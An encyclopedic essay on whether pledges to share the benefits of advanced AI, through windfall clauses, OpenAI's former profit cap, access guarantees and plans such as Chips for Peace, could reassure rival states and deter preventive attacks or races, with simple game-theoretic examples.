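# Pledges to share the benefits of advanced AI as reassurance to rival states

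## What is offered and what rival states fear

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, including what companies call artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the still more capable superintelligence. Several American companies say they are trying to build such systems, and some developers in other countries share the ambition. A country that had them well before others could gain great wealth and great power over the rest. Under benefit-sharing, one proposal for keeping the peace, the leading state would keep its lead but promise other states part of what it gains. Earlier writing mostly treated the idea as a matter of global welfare and equality. Some writers on AI policy now ask whether it could also calm a rival that fears the leader's power. Much of the answer depends on whether the rival cares more about access to advanced AI or about who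 controls it.

At the extreme, rival states fear a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries, defines this as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, describes it in military terms, as a position in which even states with nuclear weapons could not mount significant resistance, so the holder could attack anyone without fear of reprisal. The advantage might come from new weapons, devastating cyberattacks or very skilful influence operations. Patell and Guest call it "trampling" when the holder uses this power against another country's survival. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes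 the prospect for China as either the end of Communist Party rule or the end of China as a great power.

A state that expects such a future has a reason to act before it arrives, because it will be too late to resist once the leader holds a decisive advantage. Preventive action, taken now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, could mean corrupting the rival's systems by cyberattack, bombing its data centres, or putting all its resources into a competing project with little care for safety.

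A leader that wants to avoid provoking this could decline to build such systems, or could deliberately keep AI capabilities in rough balance between countries. If it means to stay ahead, it can still reassure the rival in two ways. It can renounce dominance by declaring that it will not seek or use a decisive advantage over other states. Patell and Guest use "restraint" for a similar idea, a decision not to threaten an adversary's existence even while owning systems that would make it easy. Or the leader can say little about dominance and promise to share the gains. A state can do both, but renouncing dominance addresses what the leader will do with its power, while sharing addresses how well the rival will live if the leader leaves it alone.

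### Profits, access and joint control

The offers come in three main forms. In profit-sharing, the leading state's companies or government give other countries part of what they earn from AI. An access guarantee is a promise that another state can keep using certain AI systems or the computing power that runs them. Joint control gives the other state part-ownership of the infrastructure or a real say in decisions about it.

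*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States government might offer, distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing passes on gains from AI without much changing the balance of power between giver and receiver, while power-sharing passes on technology, capabilities or decision rights that do change it. The same good can count as either, depending on its terms. If an American company lets foreign users query a model over the internet, monitors their queries and can cut them off at any time, the balance stays about the same. Unmonitored use of the most powerful models shifts it. Handing over the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would shift it further, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission.

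Money usually counts as benefit-sharing, but a large enough payment that cannot be taken back begins to look like a transfer of power. A seat on a commission that discusses ethics is a benefit, but it becomes a share of power if it carries a vote on whether to deploy a system. A leader in AI has many options between these extremes. It could offer models one to three generations behind its best, limit their speed or the number of copies, or lend computing power that can run existing models but not train new ones.

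Benefit-sharing appeals to a state that leads in AI because it lets the state keep its lead, but this also weakens it as reassurance to rivals. *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers a case where Washington wants China to stop its own most advanced AI work. China would be giving up something it could not easily rebuild, in return for benefits from a state that might later break the agreement and keep complete control of the technology. If tensions were high, China might prefer a pre-emptive attack on American data centres. The essay concludes that such a bargain may need power-sharing. It also cites the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that helped Western Europe recover after the Second World War, as a precedent for generosity with a strategic purpose. But that money went to countries that the United States was drawing into an alliance, so the precedent is weak evidence of how money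 affects an adversary's fears.

In the United States, private companies build the leading AI systems, and a company can pledge profits or access without a government decision. But rivals may not see the company as separate from the government. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to work that Patell and Guest cite. If that view persists, a company's pledge will reassure Beijing only as far as Beijing trusts Washington.

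### Whether such an advantage is possible, and whether rivals would strike

There are serious doubts that the danger is real. Patell and Guest themselves write that it is "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage will be possible. A state seeking dominance would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept, which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Those who worry imagine AI that finds an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or a missile defence that stops every missile. James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on the causes of war, disputes this in a chapter for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to the summary in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026),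 he argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Other sceptics expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

Rendall and colleagues leave open whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, comparing human speculation on the question to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They add that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis. For reassurance, then, whether rivals believe AI could enable a first strike matters at least as much as whether it could. Legislators have already heard this view. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, told a Senate committee that AGI might bring a first-mover advantage through "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon".

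Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an American race to superintelligence would give rival states a rational case for attack. Their argument rests on two premises that advocates of the race also need. The first is that whichever state builds superintelligence first gains a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. For such a state, being at an adversary's total mercy is the worst outcome. A full nuclear war would be about as bad, but a limited attack with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons need not lead to one, because neither side wants to escalate. A rival that thought it could destroy enough infrastructure to erase the lead might reasonably take that gamble.

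Katzke and Futerman then close off the ways in which a leader might escape the danger:

- The rival might not grasp what superintelligence means. But in that case it is not racing, and the leader has lost its reason to race.
- The leader might hide its progress. But the energy use, supply chains and movements of researchers would probably give the project away.
- The rival might hold back because it expects to win. But that requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

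Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game that models such a race, in which the players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, since players in a game built around a race to superintelligence are given the belief in question. The argument is also conditional. Katzke and Futerman say they assume the two premises without defending them, because they aim to show that whoever accepts the case for racing must also accept the danger of being attacked for it.

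RAND researchers were less alarmed about the same problem. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for preventive war and judged its probability low in absolute terms. They also found war relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings. The second finding matters for promises to share because it implies that some of the danger comes from the leading state. If that state might strike a challenger that is about to catch up, sharing benefits with the challenger does not remove the temptation unless the challenger gives up its own programme in return.

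Other writers give reasons to think that strikes would fail. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND essay, responds to a proposal that the great powers deter one another by threatening each other's AI projects. It objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though their own quotation from Donald Trump ("WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!") seems to weaken that reason. They accept that a government might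 still risk war, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the other side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

The two camps agree more than their conclusions suggest. Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, points out that in the RAND work, war becomes more likely if leaders come to believe in very powerful AI, so informing them fully has a downside. In the passages that Import AI quotes, the odds of attack peak when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and lasting gains for whoever comes first. Those expectations are close to Katzke and Futerman's premises. Similarly, in a series of RAND exercises on how the American government should respond to AGI, participants who saw a first-mover advantage in AGI called for a more aggressive response (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

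Whether a strike could be both limited and effective remains disputed. On bombs and missiles, the doubters have the better case because their objections are concrete, whereas Katzke and Futerman establish only that a rival might judge a limited attack worth the risk. Cyber sabotage is harder to judge. The RAND objections hardly apply to an all-out race or the theft of model weights, neither of which requires a war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, regard an all-out race driven by hopes of an overwhelming and lasting advantage as a serious danger to American security in its own right. All of these judgments are tentative. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, notes that the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China has received comparatively little rigorous attention.

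### A worked comparison

A simple numerical example shows how a promise to share can affect a rival's decision. It draws on the literature on preventive war, in which a state compares acting now with living beside a stronger neighbour later. (Robert Powell's 2006 work on how a coming shift in power can cause war even between well-informed states is a standard reference.) The numbers are invented, on a scale where 0 is the worst outcome.

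- *A* is the value to the rival of acting now, averaged over success, failure and retaliation.
- *t* is the chance that the leader subordinates the rival if it waits. Following Katzke and Futerman's ranking, that outcome is worth 0.
- *b* is the value of surviving but falling behind.
- *s* is the value of the promised share, and *h* is the chance that the leader delivers it, given that it has not subordinated the rival.

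The rival acquiesces if

(1 − t)(b + h·s) > A

Suppose A is 70, b is 60, s is 30 and h is 0.8. If t is 0.1, waiting without an offer is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54, so the rival acts. The offer raises the value of waiting to 0.9 × (60 + 24) = 75.6, so the rival acquiesces. If t is 0.3, waiting with the same offer is worth only 0.7 × 84 = 58.8. Even certain delivery (h = 1) would raise this only to 63, less than the 70 from acting.

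| Chance of subordination (t) | Waiting, no offer | Waiting, offer with h = 0.8 | Waiting, certain delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 84 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 54 | 75.6 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 67.2 | 72 |
| 0.3 | 42 | 58.8 | 63 |

Sharing works by raising h·s. It can change the rival's choice when the fear of subordination is small. At t = 0.2 the choice depends on whether the rival believes the promise, so costly signals (acts whose expense or risk makes a promise believable) would help there. Above about t = 0.22, a promise of this size is not enough even if the rival fully believes it. To win over the rival at t = 0.3, with delivery still at 0.8, the leader would have to promise a share worth more than 50 rather than 30.

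Sharing control lowers t, because a rival with a veto over the most dangerous uses of a system, or with its own copy, has less reason to fear subordination. A smaller gap in capability also lowers t. IAPS argues that China is unlikely to lose its standing if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. A transfer of money lowers t only when it is large enough to let the rival keep up, at which point benefit-sharing becomes power-sharing.

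The value of t can also change while the leader's intentions stay the same. Patell and Guest list three things an adversary may be unsure of: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use one to trample others. The product of these three probabilities is t. If the rival puts them at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, t is 0.1. If progress in AI then convinces the rival that the advantage is possible and 75 per cent likely to go to the leader, t rises to 1 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. The offer that used to work now fails, even though the rival thinks no worse of the leader than before. Renouncing dominance affects only the third probability, that the leader would use its advantage to trample others.

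The table does not favour renunciation over sharing in every case. In its top row the rival has no fear of subordination, yet without an offer it still acts, because falling behind is worth 60 and acting is worth 70. Such a rival wants something in exchange for accepting second place. This result depends on A, the value of the rival's best available action. The RAND objections to preventive attack are reasons to lower A. If a strike would probably fail and invite retaliation, A might be 40, and the rival would wait at every value of t in the table, even without an offer. But a rival that rules out bombing can still race, so the calculation has to be redone for each kind of preventive action. A promise that is unnecessary to prevent air strikes may be too small to prevent a race.

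The model also treats s and t as independent, which makes large offers look more reassuring than they are. The more valuable advanced AI is, the more the leader can share and the more power it will hold. Patell and Guest warn that new oversight rules for AI-derived weapons, meant to reassure, could signal to adversaries that such weapons are coming. Promising an enormous share may have the same effect, since only a state that expected an enormous lead would have reason to do so.

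## Sharing profits: the windfall clause

Advanced AI could create so much wealth that even a small share would leave a country much richer. Suppose it made the world economy ten times larger, and a country that now produces 15% of world output ended up with only 5% of the new total. That country would still be more than three times as rich as before. Because extra money matters less to those who already have plenty, the remaining wealth would add less to its welfare than the share it already had, and a reckless race for the rest would put both at risk. Competitors that do not yet know who will win have a further reason to favour sharing, because a rule that the winner pays the losers insures everyone who might lose. A rival government that reasoned this way could watch another country win without doing anything drastic.

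In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, working with the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, proposed a contract that would put such sharing into practice. Their main concerns were unemployment and inequality, but they also hoped the clause would steady international relations. A company that signs must donate part of its profits if they ever become extreme, which the report roughly defines as at least 1% of world output (the combined GDP of all countries). The company signs with a "distributor", an organisation that spends the money for the common good or passes it on. The report assumes that the money should go to the whole world, but leaves open whether it would be split equally among states, divided by population, or given first to poorer countries.

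Companies are supposed to sign years before they have a realistic prospect of such profits, because an unlikely and distant debt costs little now. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, and would then owe $488 billion every year. Discounted at 10% a year, that debt has a present value of about $65 billion, so a 1% chance of owing it has an expected cost of about $650 million. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away about $414 million in the same dollars. The low expected cost also protects directors under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, because O'Keefe and colleagues expect courts there to judge the clause by its likely cost at signing. A company that can already see the windfall coming has much less reason to sign.

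A formula, the "windfall function", sets the amount owed. O'Keefe and colleagues want it to meet six criteria:

- Transparency: outsiders can easily check what a company owes and whether it has paid.
- Scale-sensitivity: the amount depends on the size of the world economy, so that general growth does not turn ordinary profits into a windfall.
- Adequacy: the sums are large enough to make a difference to the problems that motivate the clause.
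- Pre-windfall commitment: companies owe small amounts before their profits become extreme, which shows that they mean to pay and gives the distributors practice.
- Incentive alignment: a company always keeps more by earning more, so it has no reason to hold its profits down.
- Competitiveness: signing does not put a company at a serious disadvantage against companies that have not signed.

To show that these criteria are compatible, the report offers an illustrative set of brackets, which work like those of an income tax.

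| Profits as a share of world output | Share given away within the bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company whose profits equal 2% of world output would owe nothing on the first 0.1%. It would owe 1% of the next 0.9%, which is 0.009% of world output, and 20% of the last 1%, which is 0.2%. The total is 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of the company's profits.

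When the report appeared, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned enough to reach the second bracket. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06% of world output and would have owed nothing. World output has since passed $100 trillion a year, so the 1% rate now starts above $100 billion of pre-tax profit and the 20% rate above $1 trillion. No company yet has annual sales of $1 trillion, let alone profits, so every AI developer and chip maker falls in the bottom two brackets. A chip maker that earned $200 billion would owe at most $1 billion. A developer such as OpenAI is even further from the 20% bracket, which starts at twice the company's entire value in October 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* gives that value as $500 billion.

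Even if the clause were triggered, the winning company would keep most of the money. In the $5 trillion example, it gives away $488 billion and keeps about $4.5 trillion before tax. Spread equally over ten billion people, that is about $49 each, so a rival country with a tenth of the world's population would receive about $49 billion a year. A company whose profits equaled 10% of world output would give away 1.8% of world output and keep 8.2%. A clause meant to satisfy a great power would need much higher rates, which would discourage companies from signing.

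### Why a promise to share can slow a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to develop a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

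When every team knows how capable the others are, the outcome depends on the gap in capability between the leader and the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader that has chosen safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. That figure is also its chance of success, and so its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays only if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, that is, if s > Δ/e

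The highest safety level at which the leader can still win is Δ/e, the gap divided by enmity, or full safety if the gap is at least as large as enmity. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. If enmity were 0.2, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in most cases. More surprisingly, so does giving teams information about capabilities, and the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technologies, merging projects or agreeing on common aims, but they do not mention sharing profits.

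Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added that option. In their version the winner gives away a fixed share of the prize, τ. A second number, d, measures how each competitor regards the causes that receive the money. At d = 0 a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. Because the winner keeps less and the losers get some value from the donations, the gap between winning and losing shrinks. The competitors then behave exactly as they would in the original race with a lower level of enmity:

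effective enmity = e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

In the same race, with a gap of 0.2, enmity of 0.5 and d of 0.3, effective enmity falls to about 0.29 if all competitors pledge half the prize. The leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.68, so the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 32%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.58 and the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.41. Both gain because the prize is much more likely to survive. The 2020 brackets would do far less. Under them, a company with profits at 2% of world output gives away about a tenth of those profits, and with τ at 0.1 the risk of disaster falls only to 57%.

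Bova and colleagues found that companies would often gain by signing even very demanding clauses. In their standard case, with two competitors and enmity of 0.5, a company gains by pledging the whole prize as long as d is no more than about 0.4. Companies would accept a wider range of clauses in a more dangerous race, whether the danger comes from more competitors, greater enmity between them, or a bigger advantage from cutting corners. Even after learning who is ahead, companies usually prefer the clause to having none, though the leader would like a weaker one.

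The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would take full precautions anyway. In the model, such a leader gains nothing from a clause and loses some of its profits. This is a problem for using the clause as reassurance, because rivals have most reason to fear a state with a commanding lead.

The findings also depend on strong assumptions: that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, that a disaster hurts all of them equally, that the prize can be divided, and that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues argue that the winner's promise to pay is credible because companies would not want to leave the clause during the race. But by the end of the race, the winner has already benefited from everyone's extra caution and gains nothing more by paying. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

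### When the competitors are states

Bova and colleagues leave it to future research to study clauses that cross borders and include competitors other than companies. The definitions in *The Windfall Clause* allow a nation to sign, but its formula counts profits, and much of what a state would gain from advanced AI, such as missile defence, would never appear as profit.

Enmity also means something different between states. A company that loses a market loses money, and its owners can buy shares in the winner, but a state may fear for its independence. Katzke and Futerman rank subordination level with nuclear war, which puts enmity (e) close to 1. Armstrong and colleagues set aside values above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, but some governments might have that preference.

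In the model, a pledge lowers enmity because the whole prize can be shared. If part of the prize is power over others, donating profits doesn't share that part. Suppose a rival state's enmity is 0.8, of which 0.2 comes from lost income and 0.6 from fear for its security. If the leader gave away all its profits, enmity would still be 0.6. With a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety would rise from 0.25 to about 0.33. Halving the fear for security, without sharing any profit, would lower enmity to 0.5 and raise safety to 0.4. These numbers are invented, but whenever security accounts for most of the enmity, giving away profits leaves most of it in place. A windfall clause should do more for countries that worry mainly about being left poor, which may be most of them.

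The model also leaves out attacks. Its competitors can cut corners, but they cannot bomb a data centre or steal model weights. So even if the result carried over to states, it would apply to only one form of preventive action, the all-out race.

A more practical weakness is that companies would sign the clause, while a rival state fears the companies' government. O'Keefe and colleagues state that a private contract cannot override taxation. They recommend letting a legitimate global tax replace the clause, but not a badly designed national one, and having an independent body judge which taxes qualify. That body could rule only on what a company owed under the clause, so it could not stop a legislature from taxing the money first.

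The report also argues that a clause would make seizure less likely, because taking over a company that had promised to share its profits with the world would anger other countries. But their anger would not give them a way to collect the money. Court enforcement would do little to reassure Beijing, since the report relies mainly on American courts and the United States could change the law.

The clause also gives no one outside the company a say over its AI, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. They specify that any shares given to a distributor should be non-voting. In the terms used earlier, the clause is almost entirely benefit-sharing.

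A rival would find a mutual clause more attractive than a one-sided pledge. On the report's preliminary reading, Chinese law encourages corporate philanthropy, so Chinese companies might sign as well. If the clause took effect only once the leading companies in both countries had signed, each side would get the other's pledge in return for its own. Each government could still cancel its own companies' promises.

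O'Keefe and colleagues also consider the objection that the public will take a signature to mean that the company expects to become enormous, much as a rival state might take a huge offer to mean that the state making it expects a huge lead. They reply that signing suggests the opposite, since directors who expected a windfall would fail their shareholders by giving it away for little in return. This reply does not apply to governments, which have no shareholders and may have strategic reasons to be generous.

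The report describes a corporate gift that was refused. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits on uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want a gift of that size to draw attention to how much the company had earned.

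### OpenAI's cap on investor returns

The closest thing to a windfall clause at a leading AI company was OpenAI's limit on what its investors could earn. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. OpenAI (2019) announced that first-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had invested, and that it expected lower limits for later rounds. Any returns above the limits would belong to the nonprofit, whose mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also warned that it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

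OpenAI's promise to cap profits weakened before it was tested. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a letter to employees in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would move to ordinary shares. He wrote that the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but did not in a world with many strong AI companies.

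The restructuring took effect in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The Foundation keeps the right to appoint the company's directors. It also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

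The new terms are better for the nonprofit if the company has ordinary success, but much worse in the extreme case that the cap was meant for. Suppose investors' capped returns totaled $1 trillion. If the business yielded $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the old rules, while its 26% stake gives it about $310 billion. If the business yielded $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules, while its stake gives it $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant adds.

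Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, regards the change as expropriation and does not expect the company to honour the warrant either. That prediction is a guess, and the nonprofit ended up with a very large asset and formal control. Regulators also had some influence. OpenAI had at first proposed to remove the nonprofit from its oversight role, and Delaware's attorney general reviewed the plan for more than a year before dropping any objection (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*).

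The episode is discouraging evidence about early promises, though. The supposed beneficiaries, all of humanity, had no vote on the change. The attorneys general of two American states reviewed it, and no foreign government had any standing in the matter.

The reason for the change also counts against part of the theory. In the model of Bova and colleagues, more competitors make a clause more attractive because they all sign together. OpenAI had capped its returns on its own, and as competition grew, the cap made it harder to raise money. eWeek reports that SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not converted. O'Keefe and colleagues had foreseen that investors might prefer companies without such obligations. OpenAI's cap was a looser promise than a windfall clause, since it set terms for investors and OpenAI reserved the right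 to change it. It is still the best available example of what happens to such a promise when large sums are at stake.

### Pledges and funds in 2025 and 2026

Valenti, who wants to revive the windfall clause, writes that it "has mostly sat on the shelf" since it appeared. He proposes to start with a small fee on the electricity that large AI data centres use, so that a fund exists before any windfall does. Companies and politicians have meanwhile turned to funds that hold shares in AI companies. Such a fund grows as soon as the companies gain value, so it does not have to wait for profits to reach 1% of world output.

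The most concrete pledges come from the companies. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced that the OpenAI Foundation would begin with $25 billion for health research and technical protection against AI risks. Medical advances can benefit people anywhere, but the Foundation chooses what to fund, and other countries have no claim on its money. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, while OpenAI and other companies explored ways to share profits and deal with disruption to jobs. Anthropic's pledge is a real cost to its other shareholders and does not depend on a distant threshold, but the fund does not in itself give any foreign state a right to payment.

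Proposals for government action in the United States focus on sharing AI's wealth at home. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares to a public fund. Financial Express' *50% tax on AI companies?* quotes him as saying that AI's wealth "must benefit humanity" because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. Yet the fund he proposed would benefit Americans. OpenAI has made a milder suggestion, a public wealth fund that gives "every citizen" a stake in growth from AI. Futurism's *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea* criticises this plan for tying people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry.

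Such schemes are modeled on the sovereign wealth fund, which a state sets up to manage a surplus or windfall. The best known is Norway's, which invests the country's oil revenue and, according to Prospect, now manages well over $2 trillion. These funds exist to serve the state that owns them. A rival might even find a 50% public stake worse than private ownership, because it would bring the leading AI companies closer to the government the rival fears.

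A few proposals do cross borders. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a project to build a safety net open to everyone in the world, and Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* makes the trust's case for a global dividend. Francesco Fuso Nerini of Oxford has argued that windfall taxes and wealth funds often stop at national boundaries. The Environmental Change Institute reports his suggestion that leading AI firms could contribute voluntarily through the channels that already finance development and climate projects. These plans would help people and projects in many countries, but they would do little for a government that worries about its own survival. If a dividend went directly to individuals, Beijing might well regard the regular payments from abroad as interference.

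## Guaranteeing access to AI systems and computing power

A country can get most of what it wants from advanced AI, such as better medicine, cheaper public services and faster research, by using systems it did not build. If a rival could count on using the best AI, it would have less reason to race for its own or to attack the country that was ahead. Compared with a pledge to share profits, an access guarantee lets the leader start delivering long before anyone has won the race, so the rival can see whether the leader keeps its word. Access also becomes more valuable as the technology improves, without anyone having to renegotiate a percentage.

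A state that is well behind in AI has little to gain from racing. It spends money on discoveries that the leader has already made, repeats some of the leader's accidents, and may still lose. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, argue that such a state may gain more by cutting its own investment in AI and enjoying the shared benefits, if it finds the leader's promises credible. *Sharing the AI Windfall* extends the argument to security. If even adversaries could get the security benefits of advanced AI while the United States did most of the development, both sides would feel less pressure to cut corners. Access could then ease some of a rival's fears as well as help it prosper.

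### What a leader could share, and why

Dennis and colleagues wrote their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the organisation behind *The Windfall Clause*. They count as benefit-sharing any effort that helps other countries to enjoy AI's gains, economic or social, or to enjoy them sooner. Their definition is broader than the one in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, because it takes in transfers that would shift the balance of power. They distinguish three things that a leader could share:

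- Development resources: computing power, technical talent, data, and information about how to train a model.
- Access to finished systems, through applications, through an interface that lets other software query a model (an API), or through open release of the model itself.
- Money, such as part of a company's profits or of a government's tax revenue.

They also find three motives behind calls for sharing. The first is economic growth in poorer countries, including help for workers whose jobs AI takes over. The second is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop and regulate technology according to its own needs without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical: a leading state shares to get something from other states.

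Dennis and colleagues describe four geopolitical aims that a leading state can pursue by sharing access to AI. It can make access conditional on accepting international safety standards, which compensates countries for obeying rules they might otherwise evade. It can reduce racing by making it less harmful to lose. It can strengthen collective security, for example by sharing AI that defends against cyberattacks before they spread across borders. And it can win partners, who may then support its foreign policy or help keep AI chips from its competitors.

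The last aim works against reassurance. If Washington offers other countries access so that they will help deny chips to China, Beijing has more to fear the more the offer succeeds. Dennis and colleagues discuss sharing with a competitor only briefly. They suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might offer competing states restricted and conditional benefits to assure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They warn that this would be politically harder and riskier than sharing with anyone else.

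According to Dennis and colleagues, in January 2025 the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all excluded China and Russia from the countries they served. Guaranteeing access for China would first require reversing that policy.

### Three offers of technology for restraint

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, who also co-wrote *The Windfall Clause*, proposes an exchange modelled loosely on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to spread civilian nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Member states would commit to regulating their own most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits of safe systems (especially with countries that would otherwise miss out), and stopping non-members from undercutting the agreement. The sharing could include subsidised use of models, help with adapting them to local needs, computing power reserved for running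 them, or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share.

The agreement would depend on control of the chip supply chain. O'Keefe says the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe hold more than 90 per cent of the chain's total value, so members could cut off any state that broke the rules. Most states willing to accept the package could join. O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies, and therefore whether China would get an offer. He concedes that the plan would be seriously weakened if China built its own chip industry and was not admitted. The threat of being cut off gives China a strong reason to build that industry.

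In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win" the race to superintelligence. The United States would promise not to interfere in its adversaries' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept common safety rules and limits on dangerous technology. He argues that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence would be militarily decisive even against a nuclear power, and he thinks an early treaty would collapse because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking it.

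Under this plan, the rival would get a share only after it has lost. Aschenbrenner wants the deal partly to avert "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects, but his account suggests that it would come too late. He expects tremendous incentives for a first strike at the outset, because each side will see only a limited time to act before the other pulls ahead permanently. By the time an American victory is clear, little of that time would remain. On his assumptions, no one could punish the United States for breaking its promise of non-interference either. Announcing the terms years earlier would help with the timing but not with enforcement. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) rejects the underlying strategy and argues that cooperation with China would serve American interests much better.

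In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei described a strategy for a coalition of democracies. They would secure a clear lead in AI, partly by keeping chips and other key resources from their adversaries, and use it to gain military superiority. At the same time, they would offer AI's benefits to a growing number of countries in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy for promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to stop competing and accept the same offer, which would be open to them from the beginning.

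In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, Amodei defended strict controls on chip exports to China. He said they were meant to prevent military dominance, and that China should still enjoy AI's benefits in science, medicine and quality of life. This is the clearest statement of the idea that a country can use AI without controlling it. Beijing would also have to trust the countries withholding the chips to share generously what the chips produce.

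None of the three plans offers China a share as an equal.

### When a leader gains by sharing what it knows

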